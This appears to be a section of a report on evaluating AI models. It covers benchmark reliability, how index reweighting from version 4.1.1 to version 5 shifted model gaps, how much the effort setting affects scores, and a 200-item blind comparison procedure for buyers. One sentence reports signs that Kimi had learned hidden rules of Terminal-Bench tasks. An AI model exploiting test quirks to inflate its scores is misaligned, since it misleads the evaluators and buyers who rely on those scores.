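Two tests of exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7, would have a correlation of only 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.5 between two tests with that reliability would imply a true correlation of about 0.71. *BenchBrowser* (2026) directly estimates the highest correlation that reliability allows by checking how well small random samples from a benchmark reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of models.

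*STRABLE* (2026), a study of models that work with tables, derives how agreement between two tests of the same kind increases with their size. If the true gap between two language models is 4 points, two tests the size of FrontierCode would rank them in opposite orders 38% of the time, even if both tests measured the same thing. With 1,000 items in each test, this would happen about 7% of the time.

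The next check is to split the new test into two random halves. If the halves agree closely with each other but not with the older tests, chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The cause could still be a harness or grader that favours certain models, since both halves would share it.

The comparison should also include models that were not used to build the test. *EvalBuilder* (2026) therefore reports agreement separately for pairs that include at least one new model. A related mistake is to compare a test with an average that already contains it. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between its capabilities index and individual benchmarks, but notes that this is expected because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the benchmark they are examining when they estimate each model's strength.

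Only an outcome measured outside both tests can show which of two reliable tests is more useful. If the old test favours model A and the new one favours model B, specialists can use both models on fresh work, without knowing which is which, to see which does better. They need to do this only for pairs of models on which the tests disagree, which keeps the cost down.

Hardy and colleagues tried a less demanding check, comparing their adjusted ranking with four other agent benchmarks. It agreed with them better than a ranking by plain average score did, with a mean tau of 0.79 rather than 0.46. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and other benchmarks can have the same blind spots.

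### What changed in version 5, the models or the ruler?

The index changed several times within three months, ending with version 5. Comparing the same pairs of models across these versions shows how much the choice of tests matters.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Weight on private tests or held-out answers | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 20% | 0.3 points | No figure |
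| 4.2 | 4 September | 40% | 4 points | Fable ahead |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | 45% | 6 points | Tied |
| 5 | 27 October | 60% | No figure | 8 points |

Artificial Analysis (2026) said that version 4.2 of its index removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and doubled the weight on private material to make the index harder to game. The next update added tests on which Astra did well. Version 5 then dropped SciCode, on which Fable had beaten Astra, and GDPval-AA, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) had found Astra weaker than its predecessor. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, with a 15% weight. Astra leads Fable by 20 points on that test, which accounts for 3 of the 8 points between them on the index.

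Even changing the grader can affect scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most of the tested models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

The largest headline change in version 5 was the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It had been 6 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). It was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. Since the index is a weighted average, we can see where the 12 points come from:

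| Test | Status | Private | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | Upgraded | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | New | Yes | 15% | 46% | At most 28% | At least 2.7 |
| CritPt, 40 problems | Upgraded | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kept | No | 10% | 60% | 67% | −0.7 |
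| The other four tests | Mixed | Mostly | 40% | | | At most about 1.6 |

The two new tests account for at least 6.4 of the 12 points, so much of the change comes from changing the tests. The wider gap could still reflect a real difference in ability. Version 4.3 had no test like Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific computing work, so it would not have revealed a weakness in that area.

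Keeping tests private doesn't seem to be the main reason for the wider gap. Kimi trails by 25 and 31 points on two public tests, compared with at least 18 and 16 on two private ones. If its public scores were badly inflated, the gaps on private tests should be larger. Terminal-Bench 4.0 may be an exception, since Kimi leads there and researchers found signs that Kimi had learned some of the hidden rules of Terminal-Bench tasks.

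The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights when version 5 came out. The best model with available weights scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

Artificial Analysis also points out that no single model leads on all nine tests. Opus 5.5 leads on three, Astra on two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder Full on one each. Astra's leads of 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, and 3 points on CritPt, which has 40, are both smaller than one standard error. Kimi's results are better evidence that models have different strengths, because Kimi scores 67% on one Terminal-Bench test and 34% on the other, while Astra scores about 60% on both.

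The top of the overall ranking is also uncertain. Opus led Astra by one point at launch, and Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 59, one point above Opus. Small tests make up much of a model's total, so the total has a standard error of about 1.5 points even without AA-Briefcase, whose rating scale makes its error harder to estimate. A one-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the 12-point gap to Kimi is far too large for that.

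Version 5 therefore separates strong models from weaker ones better than version 4.3 does, but it doesn't settle which model is best. It leaves more room for scores to rise and has more private material, and Artificial Analysis revised faulty questions in its knowledge test. The announcement presents the tests as reflecting real-world use but doesn't compare the scores with results from real work. Agreement with those results is the hardest criterion to meet. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that researchers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

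### The effort setting can matter more than the model

Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, a 23-point range that is nearly twice the gap between Opus and Kimi. At low effort, Opus falls just below Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scores 36 at maximum effort. Moving Opus from low to maximum effort raises the average cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04.

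Effort also matters more on version 5 than before. The range for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29, and the range for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. The new tests may reward longer reasoning, or they may spread all scores further apart, as they did for Astra and Fable.

A ranking at maximum effort compares models regardless of price, but most buyers need to know what each can do for the same money. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55, within a few points of Opus, and costs $1.27 per task, about an eighth as much. It costs 30% more than Opus at low effort and scores 20 points higher.

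### A private comparison with 200 items

Hudson, who works at a large Australian bank, recommends using public scores to shortlist models and a purpose-built test to choose among them. Testing every model in-house is impractical for a bank, because each supplier must first pass security and legal checks. A test of 200 items is enough to find a large difference between two shortlisted models.

1. Draw the items at random from recent real work. Choosing memorable failures of the current model would bias the test against it. If many requests concern the same document or project, take one from each so that the items are roughly independent.
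2. Fix the grading before running either model. Write down what counts as a good answer and which mistakes are unacceptable. Have two people separately grade about 30 answers from an older model, and clarify the rules wherever they disagree.
3. Give both models the same prompts and tools, and use the effort settings that the budget allows in daily use. Decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a failure.
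4. Remove the models' names and any phrases that identify them. Show the two answers to each item side by side in random order, and let the grader choose one or call a tie.
5. Set the ties aside and count each model's wins. Wait until all 200 items are graded, because checking for a winner after every 50 and stopping at the first significant result would raise the risk of a false winner from 5% to about 12%.

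The number of wins needed depends on how often the grader prefers one answer. These are the smallest margins that pass the usual 95% standard:

| Items on which the models differ | Wins and losses needed | Lead over all 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 4 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 5 points |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 7 points |
| 80 | 50 to 30 | 10 points |

If the models are equally good and differ on 40 items, a split of 27 to 13 or wider occurs about 4% of the time, and one of 26 to 14 or wider about 8%. For an 80% chance of reaching 27 wins, the better model must have a true win rate of about 72% on those items, which is a lead of about 9 points over all the items. The test will often miss smaller differences.

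A result of 24 to 16 is inconclusive. The first model is 4 points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 points behind to 10 points ahead. If a 10-point advantage would be worth paying for, the buyer can draw another 200 items and analyse them separately. Otherwise, the cheaper or faster model is the sensible choice.
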